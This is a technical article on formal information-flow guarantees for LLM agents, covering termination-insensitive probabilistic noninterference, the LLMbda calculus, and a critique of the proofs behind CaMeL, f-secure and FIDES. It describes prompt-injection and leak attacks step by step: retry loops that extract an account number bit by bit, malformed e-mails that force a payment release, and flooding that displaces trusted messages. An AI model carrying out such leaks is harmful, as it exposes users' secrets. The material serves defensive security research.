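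- The second program returns its input bit with probability δ and otherwise never finishes. It fails the termination-insensitive version however small δ is, because every finished run reveals the bit.

TIPNI accepts the first program as well. For the second, the pointwise maximum sums to 2δ, so TIPNI accepts it whenever δ is at most 1/2. The table compares these programs with the informed assistant, counting "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1:

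| Program | Probabilities of 0 and 1, *h* = 0 | Probabilities of 0 and 1, *h* = 1 | Sum of larger values | Equal after conditioning | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin program | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Returns 0, but finishes in only 1% of runs when *h* = 1 | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Returns *h* in half of all runs, never finishes in the rest | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 1 | No | Yes |
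| Informed assistant | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 1.98 | No | No |

The third row is uncomfortable because a program that prints the secret half the time seems plainly insecure. But a program can produce the same probabilities without ever copying *h*. Alpízar gives one that tosses a fair coin to get 0 or 1, loops forever if the result differs from *h*, and otherwise outputs it. Every run that finishes therefore outputs the value of *h*.

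Alpízar's label rules accept this program because *h* controls only the loops, but would reject a program that assigned *h* to a public variable. A condition based only on output probabilities cannot distinguish the two programs. TIPNI therefore lets a secret determine which outputs appear, and in the extreme case a single finished run reveals a one-bit secret completely.

### What TIPNI guarantees

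Garby and colleagues prove three results about the definition and check them in the proof assistant Lean. They also prove that every program in their language satisfies TIPNI.

**When the model is deterministic, TIPNI is the usual termination-insensitive condition.** Each starting state either gives one output with probability 1 or never finishes. If two runs finish with different outputs, the pointwise maximum of their output probabilities sums to 2, so the runs are incompatible. If they finish with the same output, or if either never finishes, the sum is at most 1 and they are compatible.

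**When every run finishes, TIPNI is the same as PNI.** In that case *p* and *q* each sum to 1. If their pointwise maximum also sums to at most 1, it must equal *p* at every output, and likewise *q*, so *p* = *q*.

**The difference between the outputs is at most the average probability of not finishing.** Let Δ(*p*, *q*) be half the sum of the absolute differences over the outputs. If *p* and *q* are compatible, then

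Δ(*p*, *q*) ≤ (*d*(*p*) + *d*(*q*)) / 2.

This follows from the fact that the larger of two numbers is half of their sum plus half of their absolute difference. Adding up over all outputs gives

Σₒ max(*p*(*o*), *q*(*o*)) = 1 − (*d*(*p*) + *d*(*q*)) / 2 + Δ(*p*, *q*).

The left side is at most 1 exactly when the bound holds, so the bound is equivalent to the compatibility test. In the coin program, the only difference is 1/2, and Δ is half of that, or 1/4. The average probability of not finishing is (0 + 1/2)/2, which is also 1/4.

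The figure of 1/4 understates what the customer can learn. For subdistributions, half the sum of the differences can be smaller than the largest gap in the probability of any event, and here the gap for reply 1 alone is 1/2. A customer who can tell that a run failed effectively sees "no reply" as a third output, and the total variation distance between the full distributions is also 1/2. In general, treating failure as an output adds half the difference between *d*(*p*) and *d*(*q*) to the distance. For compatible subdistributions, the total can't exceed the larger of the two failure probabilities.

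If the assistant fails in at most 1% of runs for either value of *h*, the distance is therefore at most 0.01, even for a customer who notices failures. This bound is useful only if the 1% applies to every message a customer might send. An average over ordinary traffic would not cover a customer who finds a message that makes a check fail in most runs. Alpízar states a matching result for programs that fail with probability at most *p* from any starting memory, and notes that such a limit on failures may be hard to establish. His bound on the distance is 2*p* because he does not halve the sum of the differences.

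The bound also depends on what the bank does with failed runs. If the assistant displays "Your request could not be completed" after a failed check, that message is an ordinary output, so every run finishes from the customer's point of view and TIPNI for the complete service becomes PNI. The service would then violate PNI if the error message appeared more often when *h* = 1.

When applied to integrity, TIPNI allows a stranger's e-mail to stop the assistant from finishing, which could delay a payment. It still requires that a single common *u* account for the finished outcomes, whatever the e-mail says.

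Garby and colleagues derived TIPNI using a general method from Hunt and colleagues, which weakens an information-flow property by requiring observations to be compatible instead of equal. They then discovered that Smith and Alpízar had already studied the same condition in *Non-termination and secure information flow* (2011), for a small language that can assign random values to variables. Garby and colleagues credit them with essentially the same property and with earlier versions of all three results.

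They also credit Unruh (2011), in *Termination-Insensitive Computational Indistinguishability (and Applications to Computational Soundness)*, with an equivalent condition for programs that output one bit. *Computational Soundness for Dalvik Bytecode* (2016), which concerns the code format of Android apps, gives the computational form of this condition. For any two different bits *a* and *b*, the probability that the first system outputs *a* plus the probability that the second outputs *b* may exceed 1 only by a negligible amount. Apart from that allowance, this is the pointwise-maximum test for two outputs, which takes the larger probability for each bit and adds the two. If both come from the same system, their sum is at most 1, and if one comes from each, their sum is one that the condition already limits.

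### How one run can leak more than one bit

A common defence of termination-insensitive security is that a run either finishes or does not, and so leaks at most one bit. This holds for a deterministic program if the observer sees nothing until the program ends. Askarov and colleagues show that it fails when the program produces public output along the way:

```
for i = 0 to largest possible value:
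    print i
    if i == secret: loop forever
```

The last number the program prints is the secret. Jif, FlowCaml and a similar tool for the language SPARK Ada all accept programs of this kind, because the `print` command does not depend on a secret condition and the branch that does depend on one writes nothing public. A crash leaks the secret just as well as an endless loop. One version of the program replaces the loop with a function that calls itself until the program runs out of memory for the calls.

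They also prove that an attacker can't do much better than this kind of counting. In a deterministic program that satisfies their condition, the public input determines the value of each output, so the secret can affect only where the output stops. After up to *t* outputs, the observer can therefore distinguish at most *t* + 1 cases. If the secret is equally likely to be any *N*-bit number, the chance of guessing it is at most (*t* + 1)/2ᴺ, compared with 1/2ᴺ for a blind guess. No such program can reliably reveal an *N*-bit secret in a number of steps polynomial in *N*.

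This protects long random keys but not short secrets. In an experiment with a modified FlowCaml program, a second process checked regularly whether the output had stopped changing. On a 3 GHz processor, the program leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds. From this, Askarov and colleagues estimated that leaking a credit card number with 50 unknown bits would take about 18.5 days, and they considered the attack infeasible for 128-bit keys. The bank's *h* is a single bit, so whether a second output follows the first is enough to reveal it. The limit on guessing also assumes that all values are equally likely. If they are not, a counting program can try the most likely values first.

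TIPNI, as Garby and colleagues define it, compares final states. If an agent sends e-mails while it is working, outsiders see them even when a later check stops the run. To cover this case, the bank would need a condition on the whole stream of public outputs. Hunt and colleagues treat streams separately, under the name progress-insensitivity. The counting program shows how much leakage such a condition can still permit.

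### Retry loops outside the tracked program

The limit of Askarov and colleagues applies to a single run. If ordinary code outside the tracked program detects that a run failed and starts another, the secret can leak much faster. Garby and colleagues report this flaw in CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection in which a model writes code from the user's request and an interpreter runs that code under information-flow checks. A Python loop around the interpreter retries after an error. The loop carries no labels, so each new attempt starts as if it depended on nothing secret, even though error messages from earlier attempts influenced it.

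Suppose an attacker controls what the code does in each attempt and wants a 32-bit account number. In attempt *i*, the code tries to send a secret value to an outside address only if bit *i* of the number is 1, so the policy check blocks the attempt if the bit is 1 and lets it finish otherwise. The outer loop records which happened and goes on to the next bit. It recovers the whole number in 32 attempts, while the counting program may need more than four billion outputs. The loop needs only 128 attempts to recover a 128-bit key, which is too long to find by counting.

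Each attempt satisfies the termination-insensitive condition by itself, but the loop that combines them violates it because it turns an attempt's failure into ordinary data. With a single bit *h*, a loop that prints 1 after a blocked attempt and 0 after a finished one has output probabilities (1, 0) when *h* = 0 and (0, 1) when *h* = 1, so the pointwise maximum sums to 2.

CaMeL's designers knew that error messages could carry information and censored them to reduce the effect. Garby and colleagues point out that this gives no formal guarantee. Even an empty error message signals to the loop that the attempt failed.

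A loop that repeats the task until a run finishes can also cause harm, even if it passes on no error message. If the attempts are independent, the first finished run has the same distribution as a single run conditioned on finishing. The coin program then always ends with reply 0 when *h* = 1, while both replies remain equally likely when *h* = 0. So although conditioning is too strict for a single run, it is the right comparison for a service that silently retries. It still doesn't account for the number of attempts. A program that finishes in only 1% of runs when *h* = 1 needs 100 attempts on average, and a customer may notice the delay.

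The same effect can give a stranger influence over an action. Suppose the bank's assistant decides whether to release a held payment before reading a stranger's e-mail, and releases it in 2% of runs. Otherwise, it reads the e-mail to write a note for the staff, and crashes if the e-mail is malformed. A single run releases the payment with probability 0.02 whatever the e-mail contains, and TIPNI accepts the program. But if the system retries crashed runs automatically, a malformed e-mail causes another attempt every time the assistant decides to keep the hold, so it eventually releases the payment, after 50 attempts on average.

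Garby and colleagues avoid the untracked loop by writing the whole agent, including its retries, in their tracked language. A failed label check then ends the entire run, and no code in the agent can catch the error. The agent still needs to correct faulty code, so it first tests and repairs its code on an artificial account, and moves to the real account only after it accepts the result. Information-flow errors do not arise in these tests, so code that passes them can still fail a check on real data.

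Even with the agent's own loop moved inside, a server can still restart a crashed job, or a customer can send the message again. If attempts are deterministic and show an outsider only whether they finished, three attempts can leak at most three bits through this channel. A limit of three attempts would therefore substantially restrict what leaks about an account number, but it would not protect *h*.

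## Prove the guarantee for the program around the model

A single reply from the blind assistant has the same distribution for both values of *h*, because the prompt is the same. The argument extends to a whole conversation. Let *cᵢ* be the conversation that the model receives before it writes the *i*-th public reply, *rᵢ*. A transcript of *n* replies has probability

P(*r*₁ | *c*₁) × P(*r*₂ | *c*₂) × … × P(*rₙ* | *cₙ*).

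If the program builds every *cᵢ* only from the customer's messages, public records and earlier public replies, each factor is the same for *h* = 0 and *h* = 1, and so is the product. The proof doesn't depend on how large the factors are, so the guarantee holds at any temperature, with top-k or top-p sampling, and after a switch to another model, as long as *h* does not influence these choices.

The proof becomes harder when the program also uses *h* for something else. Suppose the bank wants a model to write a note for its staff about each investigation:

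```
if h == 1: note = ask(staff_chat, "Summarise the investigation.")
reply = ask(customer_chat, message)
```

The customer sees only `reply`, and nothing from `staff_chat` enters `customer_chat`. The reply should have the same distribution for both values of *h*, but a proof now has to show that the extra model call does not change that distribution.

### Fixing the random choices

One approach is to turn the system back into a deterministic program. For each token, a sampler can take a number between 0 and 1 from the random tape and pick the first token at which the running total of the probabilities exceeds that number. Once the tape is fixed, the model is an ordinary function of the conversation. Let *f*(*m*, *t*) be the public output when the system starts in state *m* with tape *t*, and suppose that deterministic noninterference holds for every tape:

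*f*(*m*, *t*) = *f*(*m′*, *t*),  for all *m* ≈ *m′* and every *t*.

For any output *o*, exactly the same tapes then lead to *o* from both states. Averaging over the tapes gives

P(*o* | *m*) = Pr[*f*(*m*, *t*) = *o*] = Pr[*f*(*m′*, *t*) = *o*] = P(*o* | *m′*),

which is PNI. The tape can have any distribution, provided that it does not depend on the secret. A checker built for deterministic programs can simply treat the tape as one more public input.

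If some runs never finish, the system still satisfies TIPNI as long as, for each tape, the two runs agree whenever both finish. Let *u*(*o*) be the probability that a random tape makes at least one of the two runs finish with *o*. Each tape counts towards at most one output, so *u* sums to at most 1. Since *u* is also at least as large as both subdistributions, they are compatible, as TIPNI requires.

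The converse is false, as the earlier program that hides *h* behind an unseen fair coin shows. With the coin written as a bit *r*, the program prints *h* xor *r*:

| Coin *r* | Output when *h* = 0 | Output when *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

PNI holds because each column contains one 0 and one 1, but the method fails because the two entries in each row differ. The same problem affects any program that publishes a secret encrypted with a one-time pad.

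The method also fails for the assistant that writes staff notes, because the extra model call shifts the random numbers for the reply, as the fraud check did earlier. Suppose each model call uses one number from the tape, and the model answers the customer with "We are processing your transfer" 60% of the time and "We will contact you soon" otherwise. If the tape begins 0.3, 0.8 and *h* = 0, the reply uses 0.3 and the customer gets the first sentence. When *h* = 1, the note uses 0.3, the reply uses 0.8, and the customer gets the second sentence. The replies differ on this tape, but the distribution of replies is 60/40 for both values of *h*.

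The bank could change the program so that secret and public calls use separate tapes, much as O'Neill and colleagues keep separate lists for secret and public choices. The customer's reply would then always use the first number on the public tape. If an outside provider hosts the model and controls its random numbers, the bank can't separate the tapes and needs a proof that works for the program as it is.

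### Pairing the draws of two runs

A coupling pairs the random choices of two runs so that each run, on its own, still has the right probabilities. If the paired runs always produce the same public output, their public output distributions are equal. Fixing the tape is the special case that pairs every tape with itself.

*Asynchronous Probabilistic Couplings in Higher-Order Separation Logic* (Gregersen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2023) uses a more flexible rule for uniform draws from {0, …, *N*}. One can choose any one-to-one mapping *f* of this set onto itself, and then continue the proof as if one program had drawn *n* and the other *f*(*n*). The rule handles the xor program by pairing each coin *r* in the run with *h* = 0 with 1 − *r* in the run with *h* = 1. The first run prints 0 xor *r* and the second prints 1 xor (1 − *r*), both of which equal *r*.

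When both runs send the model the same conversation, the proof can pair each reply with itself, and this works for every distribution P(· | *c*). An arbitrary one-to-one mapping would change the replies' probabilities, because model replies are not uniform. For the assistant that writes staff notes, the proof advances only the run with *h* = 1 while it writes its note, then pairs the two customer replies. The proof no longer depends on where each reply's random number sits on the tape.

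If writing the note can fail, some runs with *h* = 1 never reach the reply, and the coupling proves TIPNI instead of PNI. Two subdistributions *p* and *q* are compatible exactly when there is a coupling in which the two runs never finish with different outputs. The argument about tapes above proves one direction. For the other, the coupling draws an output *o* from the common *u*, then one run finishes with *o* with probability *p*(*o*)/*u*(*o*) and the other with probability *q*(*o*)/*u*(*o*).

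The usual coupling rule applies only when both programs reach a random choice at the same point in the proof. Existing logics allow the proof to advance one program at a time or to reorder some statements, but Gregersen and colleagues show that this is not always enough. In their example, one program tosses a coin at the start and returns the result on every request, while the other tosses the coin on the first request and stores the result. The bank would have a similar pair if its assistant drafted a greeting in advance when *h* = 0 but waited until the customer opened the chat when *h* = 1. A proof that advances the early program past its random choice has nothing to pair that choice with, because the late program has not yet received a request.

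Their logic, Clutch, solves this with presampling tapes. Unlike the random tape, which lists every choice in a run, a presampling tape belongs to particular sampling statements and starts empty. The proof goes as follows:

1. When the early program tosses its coin, the proof writes a future result *b* on the late program's tape and pairs it with that toss.
2. Until the first request, *b* stays on the tape and the late program's storage is empty.
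3. At the first request, the late program reads *b* from the tape instead of tossing a coin, and stores it. From then on, both programs return *b*.

Only proof steps can write to these tapes, and the final theorem is about the original programs, which have no tapes. Gregersen and colleagues checked all their results in the proof assistant Coq. *Almost-Sure Termination by Guarded Refinement* (2024) extends the technique so that one step of one process can match any finite number of presampled draws in the other. A proof might need this to compare a specification that draws a whole reply at once with an implementation that draws it token by token. Clutch's only random operation is a uniform draw, so the bank would first have to express the softmax sampler using uniform draws.

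A probabilistic bisimulation makes a similar comparison between states. It is an equivalence relation that sorts all states of the system into classes. As Alpízar gives the definition, whenever states *s* and *t* are in the same class,

P(*s*, *T*) = P(*t*, *T*)  for every class *T*,

where P(*s*, *T*) is the probability of moving from *s* into *T* in one step. This strict form requires the two runs to keep in step, which they cannot do if only one of them writes a note. Weaker forms ignore steps that make no relevant difference. A program whose secret decides whether it finishes needs a different kind of relation, because one run can lose probability that the other keeps, so the two do not behave equivalently.

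### Deleting the secret part of the program

TIPNI requires a subdistribution *u* at least as large as the output subdistributions of both runs. One way to construct *u* is to change the program so that it doesn't use the secret, then take the modified program's output distribution.

Alpízar does this by stripping, which deletes every command that assigns nothing to a public variable. In the coin program that loops forever when *h* = 1 and *x* = 1, stripping removes the loop and leaves

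```
x = fair coin, 0 or 1
reply = x
```

Each reply now has probability 1/2, which is at least as large as its probability in the original program for either value of *h*. The stripped program contains no secret variables, so its distribution does not depend on *h* and can serve as *u*.

To prove this in general, Alpízar compares the steps of the two programs. Whenever the original takes a step, the stripped program either takes a matching step with the same probability or waits because the step changed nothing public. So for any *n*, the stripped program is at least as likely as the original to finish within *n* steps with any given public result.

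The proof works only if the stripped program can wait. In an earlier paper, Smith and Alpízar stated the result without proof and claimed that a strong simulation, in which every step needs a matching step, would prove it. Alpízar reports that this claim was wrong. For example, the program `h = 2; reply = 3` strips to `reply = 3`. The original program's first step changes only `h`. If the stripped program had to take a step at the same time, it would set `reply` too early, and the public variables of the two programs would no longer agree.

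Stripping happens before the program runs, so it cannot handle code the model writes during the run or labels that become known only then. Garby and colleagues therefore delete secret computations during execution, in a version of the run that exists only for the proof.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues call their language LLMbda. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions, with labels and a current conversation. The program-counter label, *pc*, is the label of the conditions and functions that led to the current step. The conversation has a label of its own, *ℓ*, and four operations act on it:

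| Operation | What it does | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| `send e` | Adds the value of `e` to the conversation as a prompt | Requires *pc* ⊑ *ℓ*; the new conversation label is *ℓ* joined with the label of the message |
| `recv` | Draws a reply from the model, adds it to the conversation, parses it as code and runs the code | Requires *pc* ⊑ *ℓ*; the code runs with *ℓ* as its program-counter label |
| `fork e` | Evaluates `e` on a copy of the conversation, keeps the resulting value and restores the original conversation | The value keeps its label |
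| `clear` | Empties the conversation | Requires *pc* ⊑ *ℓ*; the new conversation label is *pc* |

The shorthand `@e` sends `e` and then receives a reply. If the reply is plain data, running it just returns that data.

The condition *pc* ⊑ *ℓ* stops the earlier program, which sends "Set x = true" only if a secret is true. If the interpreter instead let the program continue and relabelled the conversation as secret, the label would be correct when the secret is true. But when the secret is false, the program never sends the message, so the conversation would remain public and anyone who could read it would learn that the secret is false. Garby and colleagues call the condition "no high upgrade" and credit it to Austin and Flanagan.

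A program can still use a model inside a secret branch if it makes the conversation secret before it reaches the branch. The assistant that writes staff notes could do it like this, where `h` carries the label {S} and the customer's conversation is public:

```
let note = fork (
    let _ = @(["S"]: "You write notes for bank staff.") in
    if h then @"Summarise the investigation." else "No note.") in
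@message
```

1. `fork` makes a temporary copy of the customer's conversation.
2. The instruction about staff notes carries the label {S}, although its text is no secret. Sending it gives the copy the label {S}. This happens for both values of *h*, so the label itself reveals nothing.
3. The program branches on *h*, and *pc* becomes {S}. The copy also has the label {S}, so the condition holds and the program may ask for a summary.
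4. When `fork` ends, the program discards the copy and restores the public conversation. The note keeps the label {S}.
5. The program sends the customer's message in the public conversation and receives a public reply.

This program makes two model calls when *h* = 0 and three when *h* = 1.

The proof needs no assumption about what the model writes, because generated code runs under the conversation's label. An attacker might persuade the model to reply with code that tries to copy a secret into a public place. If the model had read the secret in its conversation, the code runs with at least the label {S}, and everything it returns carries that label too. Garby and colleagues prove this as a lemma called confinement. Under this lemma, the label of any result is at least *pc*, and a computation either leaves the conversation unchanged or works on one whose label is at least *pc* before and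 after.

Programs can also test labels, for example to refuse an e-mail unless its contents are public. The result of a test could itself leak information, so it carries the label that the program tests against. This is safe because an observer who may see data with label *m* sees the same result in both runs when the program tests whether a value may flow to a label *k* with *k* ⊑ *m*. If the value's label may flow to *m*, the label is the same in both runs, so the result is too. Otherwise the label cannot flow to *k* in either run, so the test is false both times.

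### How the domination proof works

The imaginary run follows what Garby and colleagues call the *m*-skipping semantics, for an observer at level *m*. It works like the ordinary semantics while the relevant labels may flow to *m*. Once a computation's label may no longer flow to *m*, it replaces the computation with an empty dummy value and continues. For example, when a program calls a function with a secret label, the skipping semantics evaluates the argument but never runs the function's body. The full definition has 76 rules.

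The proof uses three lemmas. The staff-note program, with an observer who may see all public data, illustrates them. Let *c* be the customer's conversation, including the latest message, let *r* be a plain-text reply, and let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be the probabilities that the staff part finishes when *h* is 0 and 1, respectively.

**Stripping.** Every visible outcome is at least as probable in the skipping semantics as in the ordinary one. In the ordinary semantics, *r* has probability *a*₀ P(*r* | *c*) when *h* = 0 and *a*₁ P(*r* | *c*) when *h* = 1, because `fork` restores the customer's conversation whatever the staff part does. The skipping semantics uses the dummy value for the note and gives *r* probability P(*r* | *c*), which is at least as large as either because *a*₀ and *a*₁ are at most 1. In general, a skipped computation can't loop forever or fail a check, so skipping never lowers the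 probability of a visible outcome.

The skipping semantics satisfies **high-blindness**, which means it gives the same distribution for any two inputs that look the same to the observer. In the example, P(*r* | *c*) does not depend on *h*.

The probabilities in the skipping semantics sum to at most 1. This rules out the trivial choice of *u* that gives every output the value 1, which would be at least as large as both subdistributions whether or not they were compatible.

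Write *p* and *q* for the observer's subdistributions in the two ordinary runs, and *u* and *u′* for those in the corresponding skipping runs. The lemmas give

*p* ≤ *u* = *u′* ≥ *q*,

and *u* sums to at most 1, so *p* and *q* are compatible. Because the lemmas hold for every program in the language, so does TIPNI. A program that a policy check stops is no exception. When the interpreter blocks "Set x = true", the run has probability 0 for every outcome, which is never more than *u*.

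The proof uses only three facts about the model: its probabilities are not negative, they sum to at most 1 for each conversation, and both runs use the same function P. None of these restricts the shape of the distribution, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker trained the model. LLMbda treats the temperature as part of P. If a program could set the temperature for each call, the bank would need to label that setting, just as it labels a prompt. Otherwise, a program could use temperature 0 when *h* = 1 and temperature 1 when *h* = 0, and a customer could infer *h* from how much the replies vary.

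### From the proof to a running agent

These results concern a table of probabilities that nobody can compute for a real language model. A deployed agent is an interpreter that carries out one run at a time, so the bank also needs to know that the interpreter produces outcomes with those probabilities. Garby and colleagues wrote their interpreter in Lean, which also checks the proofs, and proved a theorem that connects the interpreter to the table.

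The theorem uses a table of replies with a cell for each pair of a call number *i* and a conversation *c*. When the program makes its *i*-th model call with conversation *c*, the interpreter uses the reply in cell (*i*, *c*), so it is deterministic once the table is fixed. The reply in each cell (*i*, *c*) is drawn from P(· | *c*), independently of all other cells. The theorem is that the probability of the interpreter finishing in a particular final state equals the probability that the semantics assigns to that state. It assumes that the probabilities of the replies to each conversation sum to exactly 1.

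A small program from the same paper shows how this works. It asks the model twice to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, and counts the heads. An ideal model would give these probabilities:

| First flip | Second flip | Heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 2 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Tails | Heads | 1 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| Tails | Tails | 0 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

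Each run reads two cells of the book. The cells are independent, so the run's probability is the product of the probabilities of those two cells, and the other cells don't affect it. If the program puts each flip in a `fork`, the final conversation no longer records the flips, so the two runs with one head end in the same state, which has probability 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42.

The book needs call numbers because a program can send the same prompt from two forks. If the book had only one cell per conversation, both calls would always receive the same reply, and two flips could never give exactly one head. But the call number also brings back the difficulty with fixed tapes. In the staff-note program, the customer's reply comes from cell (2, *c*) when *h* = 0 and from cell (3, *c*) when *h* = 1. Both cells have the distribution P(· | *c*), but a given book can contain different replies in them, so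 a proof that fixed the book would fail here. The domination proof avoids this problem by comparing the distributions directly.

In live use, the book is a connection to a model provider, and looking up a cell means sending a request over the network. The code that sends the request is outside the proof, which treats it as an unknown function. The guarantee for a running agent therefore depends on several assumptions that Lean cannot check:

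- The distribution of a reply depends only on the conversation. Nothing else that varies with *h*, such as a provider's memory of the staff conversation, may affect it.
- Given their conversations, the replies are independent of each other. If the provider reused random numbers, each reply could have the right distribution by itself, but similarities between replies could reveal how many hidden calls took place.
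- The program contains all its data sources and tools. Garby and colleagues name this as a limitation, because real tools are external services that can change while the agent runs.
- The developers label the data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. If the bank's database returned *h* without the label {S}, the theorem would still be true, but it would not protect *h*.

### Endorsing untrusted data

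Without exceptions, TIPNI also protects trusted actions from untrusted data, because it holds for every observer level. This protection can be too strict for a useful agent. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that answers incoming e-mails and puts a category in the subject line of each answer. Its e-mail tool accepts only trusted subject lines, but the category carries the label {U} because it comes from a model that has read a stranger's e-mail. The `endorse` command lets the program relabel the category as trusted.

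The command must not make secret data public at the same time. To prevent this, Garby and colleagues split each label into a trust part and a secrecy part. The result of `endorse` takes its trust part from the new label that the program asks for and its secrecy part from the old label, and the interpreter then joins this with *pc*. If the program asks for the empty label, which stands for trusted and public, the results are:

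| Label of the value | *pc* | Label after endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| {U} | empty | empty |
| {S} | empty | {S} |
| {U, S} | empty | {S} |
| {U} | {U} | {U} |

In the last row, untrusted data has influenced which step the program reached, so the endorsement has no effect. An attacker who gets a model to write `endorse` commands therefore gains nothing from them as long as the model's conversation has the label {U}.

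Insulated TIPNI is the guarantee that still holds when a program endorses data. It means that TIPNI holds for every observer who may see both trusted and untrusted data and is restricted only by the secrecy part of the labels. In the bank's case, whatever e-mail a stranger sends and whatever endorsements the program contains, the two values of *h* still give compatible subdistributions over what the customer sees. The three lemmas also prove insulated TIPNI, and plain TIPNI is the special case in which labels have no trust part to relabel.

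The theorem holds for any division of labels into two independent parts. If the parts swap roles, the same command becomes declassification, which makes secret data public, and the theorem guarantees that trusted actions remain protected from untrusted data. The theorem is still true but guarantees nothing if the division lets a program change the whole label.

Insulated TIPNI does not limit how much a stranger can influence trusted actions through endorsed data. Garby and colleagues suggest two restrictions to limit this influence, but have not proved guarantees for either.

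One restriction is to endorse only values from a short, fixed list. With *n* possible values, the attacker can choose at most log₂ *n* bits per endorsement, or about 1.6 bits for three categories. If the program tests whether the untrusted value is on the list before endorsing it, *pc* becomes {U}, and an endorsement inside that branch has no effect. The program therefore endorses a copy and then tests that copy. If the copy is on the list, the program uses it; otherwise it keeps the original, which is still untrusted.

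The other restriction prevents one endorsement from leading to more. Suppose a program endorses a stranger's text and then gives it to the model that writes the agent's code. The resulting code runs as trusted, so any `endorse` commands in it work. To block this, Garby and colleagues add a third tag, E. It marks every endorsed value, and later steps can't remove it. A wrapper around `endorse` stops the run if the value already has this tag, and the parser rejects generated code that uses the original command.

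The guarantee this second restriction provides is hard to state exactly. One program might use an endorsed untrusted value to decide whether to endorse another. A different program might first choose between the two possible results and then endorse the one it chose. Both produce the same final values with the same labels, but only the first lets an attacker decide whether an endorsement happens. No condition defined only on outputs, including TIPNI, can distinguish them.

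Neither restriction solves the problem when a customer asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file. The account number comes from that untrusted file, and it can't come from a short list. The tag E shows that the program endorsed the number, but does not limit which number the file can supply. The only justification for trusting the number is that the customer asked the assistant to pay whichever account the file lists.

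## Judge what existing agent systems have proved

Garby and colleagues allow the model to have any distribution over replies and prove TIPNI for every program in their language. Designers of other agent systems also claim protection against leaks or prompt injection, but what they have proved varies widely. Four questions make the claims comparable:

- Does the formal account treat the model as a function, as a distribution or as a black box?
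- What has to match between two runs: the sequence of actions, the resulting values or the probabilities?
- Which flows does the guarantee leave out?
- Does the statement still hold when the model samples its replies?

Most of these systems build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which cannot call tools, reads that text and returns values.

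### f-secure: equal probabilities for the plan

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, split an agent into a planner, an executor and a security monitor, a design they call f-secure (short for "flow-secure"). The planner is a language model that writes one step at a time, naming a tool or another model and its input. The monitor withholds untrusted results from the planner, which can still refer to them by a placeholder such as "output of step 1". When a step runs, the monitor replaces the placeholder with the actual content, and the executor calls the named tool or model. The agent can therefore summarise an untrusted file without its planner reading it.

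Wu and colleagues describe the planner by the conditional probability of its next step, given the user's query, the earlier steps and their outputs. Let *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ be two collections of data that agree on every trusted item, and let π be a sequence of steps. "Execution trace non-compromise" requires

Pr[π | *q*, *Q*₁] = Pr[π | *q*, *Q*₂],  for every query *q* and every π.

This is PNI for integrity, where the observed output is the sequence of steps. The definition requires probabilities to be equal, so a planner can satisfy it even if it chooses different steps from run to run.

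The proof is less consistent. One line states that the earlier steps are equal under *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, which is false for a sampled planner, because two runs on identical data can already differ. A later line equates the conditional probabilities of the next step, which is what the definition needs. The argument can be repaired by fixing one possible history and comparing its probability in the two cases. Let *sᵢ* be the *i*-th step and *oᵢ* the trusted part of its output. The history has probability

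∏ᵢ Pr[*sᵢ* | *q*, earlier steps and trusted outputs] × Pr[*oᵢ* | *q*, steps up to *sᵢ*, earlier trusted outputs].

The planner's factors are equal because the planner receives the same text in both cases. The output factors are equal if untrusted data cannot affect anything with a trusted label. Summing over all possible trusted outputs then gives the definition.

The f-secure pipeline has a retry rule that this argument does not cover. When a step fails, the planner writes a replacement, and the failed step never enters the trace. Suppose a customer of the bank asks the assistant to deal with an invoice. The planner chooses "extract the total" half the time and "forward the file to staff" otherwise. If a stranger's malformed invoice always crashes the extraction tool, the planner draws again until it chooses to forward the file:

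| Invoice | Trace contains "extract" | Trace contains "forward" | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Malformed, planner tries again | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Malformed, failure ends the run | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With retries, the stranger changes the plan's distribution. If the failure ended the run instead, the outcomes would be compatible with those for the well-formed invoice, as TIPNI requires. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on availability from their threat model, and a crash might count as one. But their definition allows untrusted data to differ in any way, so the theorem needs the extra assumption that this data cannot determine whether a step succeeds.

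Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) also object in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the implementation of f-secure allows implicit flows to affect plans. The e-mail search tool shows how this could happen. It labels each message by its sender and lets the caller limit the number of results. If it returns the ten newest matches, a stranger who sends ten matching messages can push a colleague's message off the list. The planner reads no untrusted text, but the stranger has still changed which trusted text it reads.

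f-secure's theorem covers the choice of steps but not the data that flow through them. A stranger can still alter a summary or supply an account number through a placeholder. *SPA* likewise criticizes f-secure for not checking whether each tool argument is trustworthy. f-secure also has no secrecy labels, so its theorem would not protect *h*.

In tests on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases, no attack succeeded against f-secure with any of four models. Against an ordinary agent running GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.6% of the standard attacks succeeded. Wu and colleagues treated every tool output as untrusted in these tests, but as trusted in separate tests of how well the agent completes tasks. The results therefore do not show how well f-secure completes tasks when tool outputs are untrusted.

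### FIDES: the effect of one path

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, attaches secrecy and trust labels to messages, tool calls and results, and checks a policy before each tool call. When a result would make the conversation more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. A quarantined model can read the variable and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. FIDES can include the format in the label, so a policy may allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would block free text.

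Garby and colleagues describe FIDES as having a noninterference theorem for one agent loop, but in the FIDES paper, Costa and colleagues claim a weaker property, explicit secrecy. They reject noninterference as too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any tool call with public effects after a call that may have read a secret.

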